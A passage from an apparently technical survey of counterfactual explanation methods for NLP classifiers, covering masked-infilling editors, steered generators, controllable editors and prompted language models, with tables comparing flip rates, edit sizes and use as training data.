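A gap where BERT gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80, while a gap where it gives four words 0.25 each has an entropy of 1.39. RELITC fills the lower-entropy gap first, runs BERT again with the new word in place, and recalculates the entropy of the remaining gaps. It leaves the most uncertain gaps until last, when there is more context.

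Betti and colleagues compared RELITC with MiCE on two sets of Yelp business reviews, one of full reviews and one of single sentences, and on tweets classified by whether they were offensive or sexist. The classifiers they explained were built on BERT or RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Flip rate: RELITC | Flip rate: MiCE | Words changed: RELITC | Words changed: MiCE | Seconds per text: RELITC | Seconds per text: MiCE |
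|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.943 | 0.999 | 12.4% | 23.9% | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Yelp sentences | 0.970 | 1.000 | 15.0% | 19.0% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.998 | 1.000 | 20.4% | 24.6% | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Sexist tweets | 0.784 | 0.983 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 0.5 | 12.1 |

RELITC's edits are smaller on average, but the averages cover only successful edits, which favours a method that fails on the hardest texts. Betti and colleagues also compared the methods text by text, counting each failure as a loss. RELITC still made the smaller edit more often than not on all four datasets, though on at least one the split was only about 53% to 47%.

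The new filling order explains little of the difference in edit size. When RELITC filled its gaps from left to right, it changed 12.9% of the words in Yelp reviews, compared with 12.4% with the new order, and its edits to offensive tweets were slightly smaller than with the new order. The new order mainly helped by modestly improving fluency on the longer reviews. A more likely reason for the smaller edits is that BERT puts exactly one token in each masked position, whereas T5 can fill a gap with a phrase of any length. This restriction also means that RELITC cannot delete a word or replace it with a longer phrase unless the original word already consists of several tokens.

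### Changing one word at a time

MiCE hides a whole set of words and then tests the result. TIGTEC, a method from Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, hides one word, tests the possible replacements, and only then moves on to another. A masked language model proposes 50 replacements for the hidden word, and TIGTEC ranks the resulting texts by

$$\text{cost}(x') = -\bigl(p(y' \mid x') - \alpha\, d_s(x', x)\bigr)$$

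where p is the classifier's probability for the target label y′, d_s is the difference in meaning between the two texts according to a sentence-embedding model, and α, set to 0.3, is the weight on preserving meaning. At each step, TIGTEC tries this for the four most important words of the most promising text so far, which means up to 200 runs of the classifier. It accepts a two-label counterfactual only if the target label's probability reaches 0.65, so the result is not right on the decision boundary.

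The standard version measures importance by attention, the weights the classifier uses to combine information from different tokens. Another version uses SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values that needs only the classifier's outputs. Bhan and colleagues tested both on 1,000 IMDb reviews of at most 100 words, with a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Method | Flip rate | Words changed |
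|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99.6% | 18.0% |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 2.3% |
| TIGTEC, with attention | 98.2% | 4.2% |
| TIGTEC, with SHAP | 92.7% | 4.5% |

MiCE changed about eight times as many words as CLOSS, Pope and Fern's swap-based search, and four times as many as TIGTEC. Short film reviews may favour methods that swap single words, since one or two sentiment words often decide the label. Even so, the comparison shows that much smaller edits than MiCE's are possible for such reviews.

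TIGTEC also does not need an editor that knows the target label. Its masked language model proposes words that fit the context, and TIGTEC uses the classifier's probabilities to select those that favour the target. Further training the masked language model on film reviews barely changed the flip rate or the number of words edited. The choice of which words to mask mattered more. Choosing them at random instead of by attention raised the share of words edited from 4.2% to 9.4%, but lowered the flip rate only from 96.2% to 92.0%. As with MiCE on IMDb, attribution mainly makes the edits smaller.

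### Learning the mask

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradient and the binary search with a rationale model, a two-part classifier that learns which words to hide. The first part selects a limited share of the words, called the rationale, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. The user sets this share in advance, for example at 30% or 50%. CREST then hides the rationale, puts the target label in front of the text, and has a small T5 model fill the gaps.

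A gradient shows which words affect an existing classifier, whereas CREST's mask shows which words its own rationale model uses, so the resulting edits explain different models. Treviso and colleagues also measured validity differently, by checking whether a separate RoBERTa classifier assigned the target label to the edited text. For this comparison, they ran MiCE with a small T5 model, as they did CREST, and turned off its filtering of invalid edits, so its results are not comparable with the flip rates above.

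| IMDb counterfactuals | Given the target label by the separate classifier | Edit distance, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 93.4% | 14% |
| MiCE, with binary search | 72.1% | 20% |
| MiCE, 50% hidden | 83.2% | 65% |
| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.8% | 33% |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.2% | 66% |

CREST matches the human editors' success rate only when it changes about two-thirds of the review, nearly five times as much as they did. Changing that much is closer to writing a new review than to editing one. In one example, CREST turned a warm review of a film with lifelike teenage characters into a string of complaints ending "the movie is a waste of time for me". With 30% of the review hidden, CREST was only slightly more successful than MiCE using binary search, and its edits were larger. It did better on SNLI, where hiding 30% of the text produced smaller edits than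 MiCE's search (29% against 35%) with almost the same success rate.

People preferred CREST's texts to MiCE's when both methods hid half the words. On a five-point scale, two annotators gave CREST's IMDb reviews an average of 4.06 for validity and 3.44 for naturalness, compared with 2.76 and 2.29 for MiCE's. The human edits scored 4.60 and 4.36. However, CREST's reviews had scored better than the human ones on fluency, which Treviso and colleagues measured using the language model GPT-2.

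### Feeding the counterfactuals back

Because the mask comes from a trainable model, the counterfactuals can also help to improve it. Treviso and colleagues train a new rationale model on pairs of texts, each an original and its counterfactual, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\bigl(\lVert z - z^*\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z^*\rVert^2\bigr)$$

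The first two terms penalise wrong labels on the original and on the counterfactual. The last term compares the words the new model selects in each text (z and z̃) with the words CREST hid in the original (z\*) and the words the editor put into the counterfactual (z̃\*). For the film review, the model should select "superb" in one version and "wooden" in the other.

To test whether the new rationales were better, Treviso and colleagues had an editor refill the selected words and counted how often the model's label changed. The share of labels that changed rose from 81.2% to 86.4% on IMDb, but only from 70.0% to 70.7% on SNLI. The IMDb gain suggests that the model now selects words that matter more to its label, although the test resembles the process that created the training pairs.

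The effects on accuracy were mixed. Models trained on IMDb improved from 79.8% to 81.1% on SST-2 and from 88.5% to 89.3% on Yelp, but the SST-2 gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. On a version of SNLI that people had revised to change the labels, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 67.0%.

### What these methods require

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, which users of a commercial model usually cannot obtain, but this requirement is the easiest to remove. When Betti and colleagues replaced RELITC's gradient-based attribution with SHAP on 100 texts from each dataset, the results were comparable, with smaller edits on Yelp reviews. TIGTEC's flip rate was about five percentage points lower with SHAP, but that version also used a masked language model without extra training on film reviews. Later methods include attribution scores in a prompt to a language model.

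MiCE, RELITC and CREST need texts from the right domain to train an editor for each task, and the editor may learn a rare label badly. In the sexism dataset, only 15% of the tweets were labelled "sexist". RELITC succeeded for only 75% of tweets when the target was "sexist", compared with 97.2% when it was "non-sexist". A new language also needs a suitable editor. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) had to rebuild MiCE because the original code depended on outdated libraries, then extended it to Spanish hate speech and radiology reports. The thesis reports smaller edits than the original MiCE made.

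The mask also limits the edits MiCE can make. T5 can fill a gap with several words or none, so MiCE can lengthen or shorten a text at a gap, but it cannot add words elsewhere or move a clause. If the simplest change is to put "not" between two words that both score low, MiCE has to hide more of the text until a gap opens there. Larger masks cause other problems, because T5's original training hid only 15% of each text and MiCE hides up to 55%. Ross and colleagues found that the output tended to break down after the 28th gap, so they merged gaps that were only one or two tokens apart, which also hides the words between them.

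## Steering a text generator towards the other label

A language model can rewrite the whole text instead of filling gaps in it. The new text may then not resemble the original, so methods that do this need another way to keep the two similar.

### One loss, several weights

A common way is to combine all the requirements in one loss and search for the text that minimises it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = d(x, x') + \lambda_1\,\ell\bigl(f(x'), y'\bigr) + \lambda_2\,u(x') - \lambda_3\,v(x')$$

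The first two terms resemble Wachter and colleagues' softened problem, with ℓ as the penalty for missing the target label. The term u penalises unnatural text, and v rewards differences from the method's other counterfactuals for the same input.

The weight λ₁ trades closeness against validity. For the film review, let d be the share of words changed and ℓ the probability of "positive", and leave out the last two terms. The loss is then as follows, with the lowest value in each row in bold:

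| λ₁ | Leave the review unchanged | Change "superb" to "wooden" | Replace it with "A dreary mess…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.091** | 0.132 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 0.910 | **0.195** | 1.020 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 1.525 | **1.400** |

If the weight is too low, the best option is to change nothing. If it is too high, a new review beats a one-word edit because it lowers the probability slightly more.

The fluency weight λ₂ excludes edits such as "refund", which would otherwise score better than "decent" at every value of λ₁. Setting λ₂ too high favours commonplace sentences over the unusual word that would have changed the label. The diversity weight λ₃ makes the counterfactuals more varied, but they tend to be further from the original. No choice of weights guarantees a valid result, so each output still has to be checked with the explained model.

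### GYC: copy the text, then steer it

Words cannot change in the small steps that gradients need, so *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) changes numbers inside a language model instead. Its method, GYC, uses GPT-2, a 2019 model that writes one token at a time. GPT-2 stores numbers H, computed from the earlier tokens, that influence which token comes next. GYC adds an adjustment ΔH to them and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The idea comes from PPLM, an earlier method that steers GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment but has no original text to preserve.

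GYC works in three steps:

1. Find an adjustment that makes GPT-2 reproduce the original text. The search goes from left to right, moving on once GPT-2 reproduces a word and going back if it loses one.
2. Lower the weight on copying from 1 to 0.02 and start using a condition model, which scores how well a text meets the goal. For a counterfactual, the score can be the probability of the target label.
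3. Sample several texts from the adjusted GPT-2.

The search maximises

$$\lambda_p \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, H+\Delta H) \;+\; \lambda_r R \;+\; \lambda_H \mathcal{H}$$

The first term is the log-probability of the original text, R is the condition model's score, and 𝓗 is the entropy of GPT-2's next-token probabilities, which keeps the samples varied. There is no separate fluency term, because GPT-2 already tends to write fluent text.

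Gradients can pass from the condition model to GPT-2 only if the condition model accepts token probabilities as input instead of finished text. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a simple sentiment classifier that shares GPT-2's vocabulary and ignores word order. For other condition models, GYC samples several texts, scores each one with the condition model, and makes the high-scoring texts more probable. This method needs only the condition model's outputs, so it suits classifiers whose internals are inaccessible.

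One of GYC's edits changes "I am very disappointed with the service" to "I am very pleased to get a good service". Other edits lose the original meaning. "I have a great experience here" becomes "I have this dish", and an attempt to move "The country is at war with terrorism" to the science and technology category produces a sentence about piracy.

Madaan and colleagues measured label changes with a separately trained classifier, built on the language model XLNet, so their figures are not flip rates for the model that did the steering. The label changed for 70% of GYC's texts on short Yelp sentences, 72% on DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories) and 43% on AG News. A version of PPLM that continued from the original's first two words scored 36%, 75% and 42%. Its texts were often unrelated to the original, which helps the score when there are many labels, because any new label counts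 as a success. GYC's clearer advantage on DBpedia and AG News is that its texts stayed much closer to the original in meaning. However, the copying step is slow, and Madaan and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation for longer sentences.

### CASPer: start from a model that already copies

CASPer, the method in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022), avoids the copying search by replacing GPT-2 with BART, a language model trained to reconstruct its input. Without steering, BART returns the original almost word for word.

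BART first converts the original into a set of numbers. As it writes each token t, it computes a hidden state H_t, and CASPer adds an adjustment ΔH_t before the model's last layer converts the state into word probabilities. About 100 gradient steps find the adjustments for one output, and the search starts afresh for the next. It minimises

$$-\log p(y' \mid x') + \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_t \,\|\, \bar p_t\bigr)$$

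The first term falls as the condition model assigns a higher probability to the target label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered word probabilities p̄ have moved from the unsteered ones p. (The paper's formula has a minus sign before this term, but its text describes minimising the divergence.) If BART would give "superb" a probability of 0.95 and "wooden" 0.05, and steering changes these to 0.10 and 0.90, the penalty at that position is about 2.0. Positions where the probabilities stay the same add nothing. The penalty therefore helps preserve both the content and the fluency of the text.

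Of six methods tested on Yelp and IMDb reviews, CASPer produced the most fluent texts, as scored by GPT-2. But its texts were less similar in meaning to the originals than those of every other method except PPLM. The paper also treats low word overlap with the original as a sign of diversity, although in an explanation it indicates a large edit. The paper reports no flip rate, so it is unclear how often CASPer produces a valid counterfactual.

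Some of the outputs work well, such as one in which a reviewer who had "the terrible misfortune" of seeing a film now sees it "in it's full glory" and says "wow". Others drift badly from the original, such as a complaint about a film's 8.1 rating that turned into praise for "Asgardian" as "one of the best Nordic films ever directed".

### Training a generator to fool a critic

GYC and CASPer run a new search for every text. *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) instead introduces CounterfactualGAN, whose generator is trained once and then needs a single pass per text. CounterfactualGAN is a generative adversarial network, which means that the generator is trained against a discriminator that learns to distinguish its output from real data.

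In the first phase of training, a BERT-based model learns to encode and reconstruct texts from the dataset, and the discriminator learns to imitate the explained model's predictions. In the second phase, the generator learns to alter a text's embeddings so that they look real to the discriminator and match the target label. It must also be able to turn the result back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The loss again has weights for the target label and for preserving the original. Training requires only the explained model's outputs and a collection of texts from its domain.

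Robeer and colleagues used CounterfactualGAN to explain three kinds of model (a simple transparent one, InferSent and BERT) on three datasets. It matched the requested output better than four baselines in six of the nine combinations. For BERT on SST-2, it scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of agreement with the target labels, while the best baseline, Martens and Provost's deletion method, scored 0.65. For BERT on SNLI, it did worse than two of the baselines. In pairwise comparisons, 196 native English speakers chose its texts as the more natural more often than the alternatives. The evaluation also rewarded texts that differed more in meaning from the original, on the grounds that people must be able to notice the edit, so the results are not evidence that the edits are minimal.

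### Polyjuice: edits on request

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, train a generator on examples of edits instead of steering it towards a label. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences from several datasets. The user supplies a sentence and can add a control code, which names the type of edit. The paper illustrates the codes with the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman":

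| Control code | Polyjuice's edit |
|---|---|
| negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical (change one word) | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| resemantic (replace a phrase) | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| restructure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

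An eighth code, "delete", removes a phrase. The user can also put blanks where the edit should go. Given "It is [blank] great for kids" and the negation code, Polyjuice fills the blank with "not", while models without the codes fill it with "also" or "fun and". If the user supplies only the sentence, Polyjuice chooses the code and the blanks. A filter then discards edits that are much less probable than the original under GPT-2.

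Polyjuice generates edits without using the explained model. Changing "great" to "scary" in the sentence about kids may or may not change a classifier's label, so the classifier has to be run on the result to find out. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore points out that the explained model only filters finished edits. Polyjuice also doesn't provide true labels for what it writes, so people have to label its output before it can be used for training, as *AutoCAD* (2022) notes. Wu and colleagues consider the separation from the explained model an advantage, because edits that leave the prediction unchanged are informative too. For example, if a classifier still labels "scary for kids" as positive, it has probably missed something.

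Polyjuice trains on pairs of originals and counterfactuals, and Bhan and colleagues object that such pairs do not exist for every task. The objection is only partly right, because Wu and colleagues used general-purpose pairs and left out data related to their test tasks. But Wu and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the domain knowledge to find the edits that matter. When they added Polyjuice's edits to the training data for two sentence-pair tasks, randomly chosen edits seemed to help no more than the same amount of ordinary data, so they placed the blanks themselves. Later methods prompt an instruction-following language model instead of training a generator on pairs.

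### What people could not predict

Crowd workers judged 78% of Polyjuice's edits for SST-2 likely to have been written by a native speaker, along with 86% for SNLI and 76% for QQP, a set of question pairs, some of them duplicates. Labelling an edit to an SNLI-style pair took about 36 seconds after quality checks, while writing one by hand took about two minutes.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the edits could add to an attribution. They recruited 13 graduate students with experience in model explanation and showed them the predictions of a RoBERTa classifier on QQP, with SHAP scores for each word. The students wrote an average of six edits per example and saw the classifier's answer to each. They then predicted its answers to six new edits. Two were random Polyjuice edits, two were surprising edits that other graduate students wrote, and two were Polyjuice edits selected because the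 classifier's response contradicted the SHAP scores.

In one example, the classifier correctly labelled two questions about helping a friend with depression as duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in one of them reversed the label, although "friend" had a low score. Replacing the high-scoring words "in depression" with "suicidal" did not change the label.

The students were wrong about 45% of the selected Polyjuice edits, hardly better than guessing. Attribution and a few hand-made edits had therefore left large gaps in their understanding of the classifier. However, the selection favours edits that mislead anyone who trusts the SHAP scores, so a high error rate was partly to be expected. The study also didn't test whether seeing the answers made the students better at predicting the classifier's output, which is what an explanation should do.

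Control codes also let researchers look for patterns across many texts. Wu and colleagues applied the negation code to 895 sentence pairs that a RoBERTa classifier had correctly labelled "neutral". Adding "not" or "n't" to the hypothesis changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, but replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 93% of the time. Some of the new labels may be right, but others are clearly wrong, such as labelling "No woman is looking out the window" a contradiction of "A woman is holding a baby by a window".

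### Tailor: control over who did what

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lets the user control each phrase's role in the sentence, which allows finer changes than instructions such as "negation" and "insert". For "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the codes list the doctor as the agent, the athlete as the patient (the one acted on), the operating room as the location, and "comfort" as an active verb in the past tense. In each code, the user can also fix the exact words of a phrase, give only a keyword, or leave the wording open.

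A user edits a sentence by changing its codes, and a fine-tuned T5 model writes a new sentence to match. Swapping the contents of the agent and patient codes gives "the athlete comforted the doctor". Changing the location to a time and the verb to the present tense gives a sentence about comforting the athlete during an earthquake. The user can test whether a classifier's prediction depends on who did what to whom, or change a review's sentiment specifically by negation.

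T5 might ignore the codes and write whatever is most likely. For example, it might write that a doctor comforted an athlete when the codes ask for the reverse, because doctors comfort athletes more often. Tailor's training therefore includes 541,000 examples with deliberately wrong codes, which teach the model to avoid sentences that conflict with its instructions. These examples raised the share of phrases with the requested role from 60.3% to 70.5%, and the share with the requested content from 45.1% to 64.5%, as measured by an automatic and imperfect role labeller. Tailor's control is finer than Polyjuice's but far from reliable. Like Polyjuice, Tailor does not use the model being explained.

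### Changing one opinion and keeping the rest

A review can praise one thing and criticise another, and aspect-based sentiment analysis assigns a separate label to each. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, require a counterfactual to change the label of one aspect a\* and keep all the others:

$$f(x', a^*) = y', \qquad f(x', a_j) = f(x, a_j)\ \text{ for every other aspect } a_j$$

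The paper uses the annotated labels of the other aspects, which equal f(x, a_j) when the classifier labels the original correctly. For "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull", a valid edit changes "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" and leaves the screen dull. Changing "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" in a comment on a trackpad is not acceptable because it leaves mixed opinions about the same aspect.

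The CAVE-ABSA method first locates the words that express the opinion, using their distance from the aspect and their grammatical links to it. A language model, which the paper does not name, rewrites only those words, and a second step repairs the grammar. The method then compares graphs of the original and rewritten sentences' meanings, leaving out the part that was supposed to change. It rejects candidates that fail any of several tests, including the two label conditions, similarity, fluency and freedom from contradiction, and ranks the rest by a weighted score. Because the weights only rank finished candidates that have passed every test, a high fluency score cannot make up for a wrong label.

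| Method | Target aspect changed | Other aspects kept | Contradictory texts | Candidates retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words from a sentiment lexicon | 76.4% | 61.8% | 46.7% | 41.8% |
| Rewriting from a prompt alone | 84.8% | 64.2% | 14.6% | 52.7% |
| Attribution, then rewriting with T5 | 85.7% | 81.3% | 10.9% | 63.4% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| CAVE-ABSA without the check on other aspects | 94.1% | 69.6% | 8.4% | 72.8% |
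| CAVE-ABSA without the contradiction filter | 92.7% | 90.4% | 13.8% | 74.5% |

Without the check on other aspects, the method changes the target slightly more often but disturbs the other opinions far more. Ranking by flip rate alone would have put this worse version first. The first three columns include only candidates that passed the filter, so they overstate how well the rewriting works without it.

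Rafiuddin and colleagues then ran four other aspect classifiers on the edited texts. The best, built on DeBERTa, classified 87.2% of ordinary test examples correctly but changed its answer for the edited aspect in only 72.1% of cases, compared with 61.3% for a BERT classifier. They attribute the gap to shallow reasoning in these classifiers. Some of it may come from faulty edits, since the method relies on a classifier to decide whether the opinion has changed. In either case, an edit that changes one classifier's answer often fails to change another's, so a counterfactual for one model cannot be assumed to explain another.

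## Prompting a language model to write the edit

An instruction-following language model can edit a sentence from a prompt alone, without the training on thousands of examples that Polyjuice and Tailor required. In the simplest arrangement, it writes the counterfactual in a single pass, without access to the explained model's output, and the researcher then runs the explained model on the result. The next section covers methods that feed that output back to the generator.

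### What the prompt contains

For the film review, the prompt might be:

> A classifier labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". It labelled the review below "positive". Edit the review so that the classifier would label it "negative", and change as little as possible. Return only the edited review.
>
> Review: The plot drags, but the acting is superb.

The prompt contains the task, the text, its current label, the target label and an instruction to make a small change. A language model might output "The plot drags, and the acting is wooden." Changing the original "but" to "and" makes the sentence read better but makes the edit larger than necessary, since "wooden" alone was enough to change the label.

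A zero-shot prompt like this one contains no examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Kalyvas and colleagues use almost the same wording as this zero-shot prompt to have a model explain its own predictions.

### CORE: supplying words from other texts

Without help, a language model often makes the most obvious edit, such as adding "not". Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, tried to get more varied edits from GPT-3 by giving it words from real texts with the opposite label. Their method works in three steps:

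1. A retriever searches a large collection of texts for sentences that could serve as counterfactuals to the input. For film reviews, the collection holds about eight million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb.
2. A filter removes punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", which leaves a list of keywords.
3. GPT-3 receives the text, its label, the target label, the keywords and a few worked examples. It edits the text using some of the keywords.

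An ordinary search engine would return sentences that mean the same as the input, so the retriever needs special training. It uses two BERT models, one to convert the input q into a list of numbers and the other to do the same for each candidate p. The training data pairs each input with a counterfactual written by a person (p⁺) and with paraphrases (p⁻). Training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_j^-)}}$$

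where sim measures how well two lists match. The loss falls as the input moves closer to its counterfactual and further from its paraphrases.

One example comes from MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but with more varied sources. The premise gives the speaker's taxes as "a hundred and thirty five", and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". To turn this entailment into a contradiction, GPT-3 without the retriever wrote that the taxes "are not $135". The retriever found a sentence about an expensive computer that its owner will "probably never use", and GPT-3, given those keywords, wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". This second edit is less predictable but contradicts the premise less clearly.

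When Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 40% of the edits did not have the intended true label. The edits to film reviews were also larger than human edits, with an edit distance of 0.51 compared with 0.16.

Dixit and colleagues wanted training data, where variety can matter more than keeping edits small. They added 1,700 CORE texts to the IMDb training set of a DeBERTa-based classifier, which raised its accuracy on SST-2 from 84.6% to 90.8%. Adding human-written counterfactuals instead raised it to 88.2%, and adding GPT-3's edits made without retrieved words raised it to 88.4%.

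### FIZLE: naming the important words first

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents FIZLE, a method that uses neither retrieved texts nor worked examples. It has a naive form and a guided form. The naive prompt resembles the one above but adds a one-sentence definition of a counterfactual explanation. The guided form first prompts the language model to identify the words that caused the classifier's label, then to change as few of those words as possible. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a method that starts with the broader features behind the label and then looks for the words that express them. For the film review, these features might include the quality of the acting.

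The language model receives only the classifier's label, so its list of the words that caused that label is a guess based on what would normally make a review positive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested seven generators on DistilBERT classifiers. The table shows four of them. For each, it lists the flip rate, then the edit distance as a share of the longer text's length. Any change of label counts as a flip.

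| Generator and form | IMDb | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, guided | 78.5% (0.13) | 30.6% (0.08) | 32.5% (0.10) |
| GPT-3.5, naive | 59.2% (0.24) | 49.0% (0.33) | 56.4% (0.18) |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% (0.14) | 82.4% (0.23) | 73.6% (0.15) |
| GPT-4, naive | 99.6% (0.23) | 84.4% (0.28) | 78.0% (0.15) |
| GPT-4o, guided | 93.6% (0.39) | 62.5% (0.19) | 66.6% (0.09) |
| GPT-4o, naive | 99.6% (0.56) | 90.1% (0.55) | 79.4% (0.16) |
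| Llama 3 8B, guided | 91.0% (0.45) | 47.5% (0.20) | 44.9% (0.22) |
| Llama 3 8B, naive | 97.3% (0.52) | 75.4% (0.51) | 61.6% (0.47) |

Across the seven generators and three datasets, the naive form flipped the label more often in 17 of 21 comparisons, while the guided form made the smaller edit in 20. Much of the naive form's advantage may therefore come from changing more text. GPT-4o's naive edits to AG News, for instance, flipped 90% of the labels but had an edit distance of 0.55.

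BAE, an attack method that replaces words with suggestions from BERT, flipped 79.6% of IMDb labels with an edit distance of 0.04, much lower than that of any prompted generator. However, it flipped only 25% of labels on AG News, and because it is an attack, its edits may leave a text's true label unchanged.

### Prompted edits compared with human edits

Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison with human writers in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*. They prompted six language models to edit IMDb reviews, SNLI pairs and texts from a hate-speech dataset. Each prompt included a human-written counterfactual for the most similar text they could find and broke the edit into three steps: list the words that matter, choose replacements, and put them into the text. In one case, the steps replaced "terrible" with "amazing", "pure trash" with "hidden gem"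 and "screwed up" with "enlightened". The last swap produced the awkward "I'm still enlightened from it".

The explained models were BERT-based classifiers. The table gives the share of edits that produced the target label, followed by the number of changed tokens as a fraction of the original text's length.

| Writer | IMDb | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
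| Experts | 81.2% (0.16) | – | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 85.7% (0.14) | 59.1% (0.17) | 79.8% (0.19) | 87.4% (0.31) |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% (0.16) | 35.5% (0.15) | 41.5% (0.19) | 54.1% (0.16) |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% (0.29) | 57.1% (0.28) | 65.9% (0.21) | 76.5% (0.49) |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.3% (0.64) | 41.0% (0.36) | 38.6% (0.28) | refused |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.5% (1.37) | 41.1% (0.21) | 46.6% (0.23) | refused |
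| Mistral 7B | 95.1% (1.06) | 37.7% (0.36) | 44.1% (0.46) | 67.4% (0.69) |
| Mistral 56B | 95.5% (0.57) | 27.5% (0.23) | 31.6% (0.21) | 70.3% (0.56) |

On film reviews, four of the models had higher flip rates than the human writers, but all four made edits at least 1.8 times as large as the experts'. Edit sizes above 1 are possible because some models added a lot of new text. GPT-3.5's edits were about as large as the human ones, and its flip rate was slightly below the experts'. On SNLI and hate speech, every model had a lower flip rate than the crowd workers, though GPT-4 came close when editing premises.

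The models' edits were fluent, and GPT-2 scored many of them as more fluent than the human ones. Their faults were mostly in meaning. Nguyen and colleagues examined 28 SNLI edits and found three kinds of error:

- **Copying.** Asked to turn a contradiction into an entailment, a model sometimes repeated one sentence as the other. A sentence always follows from itself, so the label is right, but the edit explains nothing. At most 4.3% of any model's SNLI edits were copies.
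- **Senseless negation.** Llama 2 70B changed two men in costumes with fake carrot noses into two women with "real carrot noses, no hats, no sunglasses, no coats, no lights".
- **Inconsistency.** To make "People sitting on the floor" follow from a premise about people at a table, Mistral 7B kept the table and added that people "can be sitting on the floor".

### Where prompting works and where it fails

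In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write counterfactuals for four tasks, added them to small training sets, and measured how much this improved smaller models built on BERT and BART. The counterfactuals raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on sentiment and also helped on inference. They had mixed results on finding names in text and on relation extraction, which means identifying how two marked things in a sentence are related. On TACRED, a relation-extraction dataset, they lowered performance by about 4 points.

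GPT-3.5's own performance followed a similar pattern, with about 93% accuracy on sentiment classification but an F1 score of only 22% on TACRED. It is unlikely to write good examples of relations that it often fails to recognise.

Relation extraction also imposes constraints that a fluent sentence can easily violate. Li and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-3.5's edits and found two main faults:

- **Reversed order.** GPT-3.5 changed a flight that "departs from" an airport into one that "arrives at" it. The relation should then be "Entity-Destination", because the flight comes first, but GPT-3.5 labelled it "Destination-Entity".
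- **The wrong pair.** A sentence about wood that makes charcoal for painters had "charcoal" and "painters" as its marked words. GPT-3.5 wrote that beech and vine are the origin of the charcoal, which is a relation between the charcoal and the wood, not between the marked words.

When GPT-3.5 could choose the new relation itself, it also favoured abstract ones such as "Entity-Origin", which left the training data unbalanced.

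Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly identified that "Taj hindra" should become "Taj Mahal", then wrote a different sentence that repeated most of the premise. Replacing a sensible worked example with an unreasonable one lowered the smaller models' average accuracy by only 1.3 points on sentiment and 3 on inference.

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters also barely improved the counterfactuals of Llama 2 models. The chat versions, which have extra training to follow instructions, scored 10 to 14 points higher than the base versions on sentiment. They had no clear advantage on inference, partly because they often wrote a neutral hypothesis when the prompt asked for a contradiction. For example, if the premise is "A man plays a guitar", the hypothesis "A man plays a sad song" is neutral because it could be true or false.

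### Value as training data

An edit whose true label is not the intended one is especially harmful as training data, because it teaches the classifier a false answer. This may explain why the same models were useful on one task and harmful on another in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Their sentiment classifier, trained without counterfactuals, was 91.7% accurate on reviews that crowd workers had edited. Adding the models' edits to its training data raised this to between 93.4% and 95.3%, and adding human edits raised it to 95.9%. None of the edits improved accuracy on ordinary reviews.

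On ordinary SNLI pairs, human edits raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7%, but the language models' edits lowered it to between 48.7% and 63.5%. On edited hate-speech texts, human edits raised accuracy from 83.3% to 94.3%. The best model edits, from GPT-4, raised it only to 86.0%.

Generators that made smaller edits tended to produce better training data, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.60, but with so few generators this evidence is only suggestive. The language models may also have seen the public human edits during training, since one of GPT-4's edits was identical to a human one.

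### Language models as judges

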